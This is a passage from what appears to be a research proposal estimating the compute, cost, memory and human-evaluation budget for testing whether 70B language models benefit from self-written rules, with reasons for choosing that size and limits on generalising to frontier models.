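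STaPLe uses up to 49 generations per prompt. Ramji and colleagues limited rules and critiques to 500 tokens each and revisions to 1,024. If the first response has the same limit as a revision, the model generates at most about 33,400 tokens per prompt, or 2.7 billion for the 80,000 prompts across four iterations. Generating a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, so a 70B model would need at most about 3.7 × 10²⁰ operations to generate them all.

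An Nvidia H100, the kind of processor Ramji and colleagues used, might sustain 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on this work, about a fifth of its peak. Generation would then take about 520 processor-hours and fine-tuning might add about 80, for a total of roughly 600, compared with about 70 for an 8B model. Responses are usually shorter than the limits, which would reduce the total, but failed runs and tuning would add to it.

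| | Processor-hours | Cost at an assumed $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One 70B run | 600 | $1,800 |
| Ten versions at 70B, three runs each | 18,000 | $54,000 |
| The same at 8B | 2,100 | $6,300 |

Even if this estimate is too low by a factor of three, a well-funded university group could afford the experiment. Human judges could cost more than the computing. Comparing two versions at both sizes takes 8,720 judgments, which would cost about $9,000 to $90,000 at Lambert's prices of one to ten dollars each. It would make sense to have people judge every prompt only when comparing self-written rules with no rules, and a random sample of prompts for the other comparisons.

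Memory is a more difficult limit. Storing 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes 140 gigabytes, and training needs several times more than that, while an H100 typically has 80 gigabytes. Fränken and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B on eight 80-gigabyte processors with an optimiser that stores less information per parameter than the one they used for Mistral 7B. A controlled comparison should use the same optimiser at every size, which may require a second server for the 70B model.

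### Why 70 billion?

Seventy billion parameters is a convenient size to test, not a natural threshold. Meta and Alibaba have released several open models of about that size, along with smaller models in the same families, and one server with eight processors can run them and, with some care, train them. The best evidence for a threshold comes from sudoku, where Song and colleagues found that only models of about 70 billion parameters gained much from checking their own solutions, though several others of that size gained little or nothing. Other apparent thresholds came at different sizes, and Qwen2 7B solved more school mathematics problems than Llama 3.1 70B. If rules stopped helping between 8 and 70 billion parameters, researchers would need to test intermediate sizes and models with different amounts of training to find out why.

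Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 also date from 2024, and their 70B models are far weaker than the frontier systems of late 2026. Parameter counts are a poor way to compare the two groups because many developers don't publish them and many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each word. A positive result would make it more plausible that frontier models could benefit from their own rules, but those models may have little left to learn from such rules. A negative result might not apply even to a current model of the same size. The team could check whether the result holds for newer models fairly cheaply by repeating the main comparison on a recent open model of about 30 billion parameters.

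These models are old enough that much stronger ones now exist, so researchers can let a 70B model write its rules and choose its revisions without help, then use stronger models and human experts to find the mistakes it missed. The developer of the most capable model has no stronger model to check it with.
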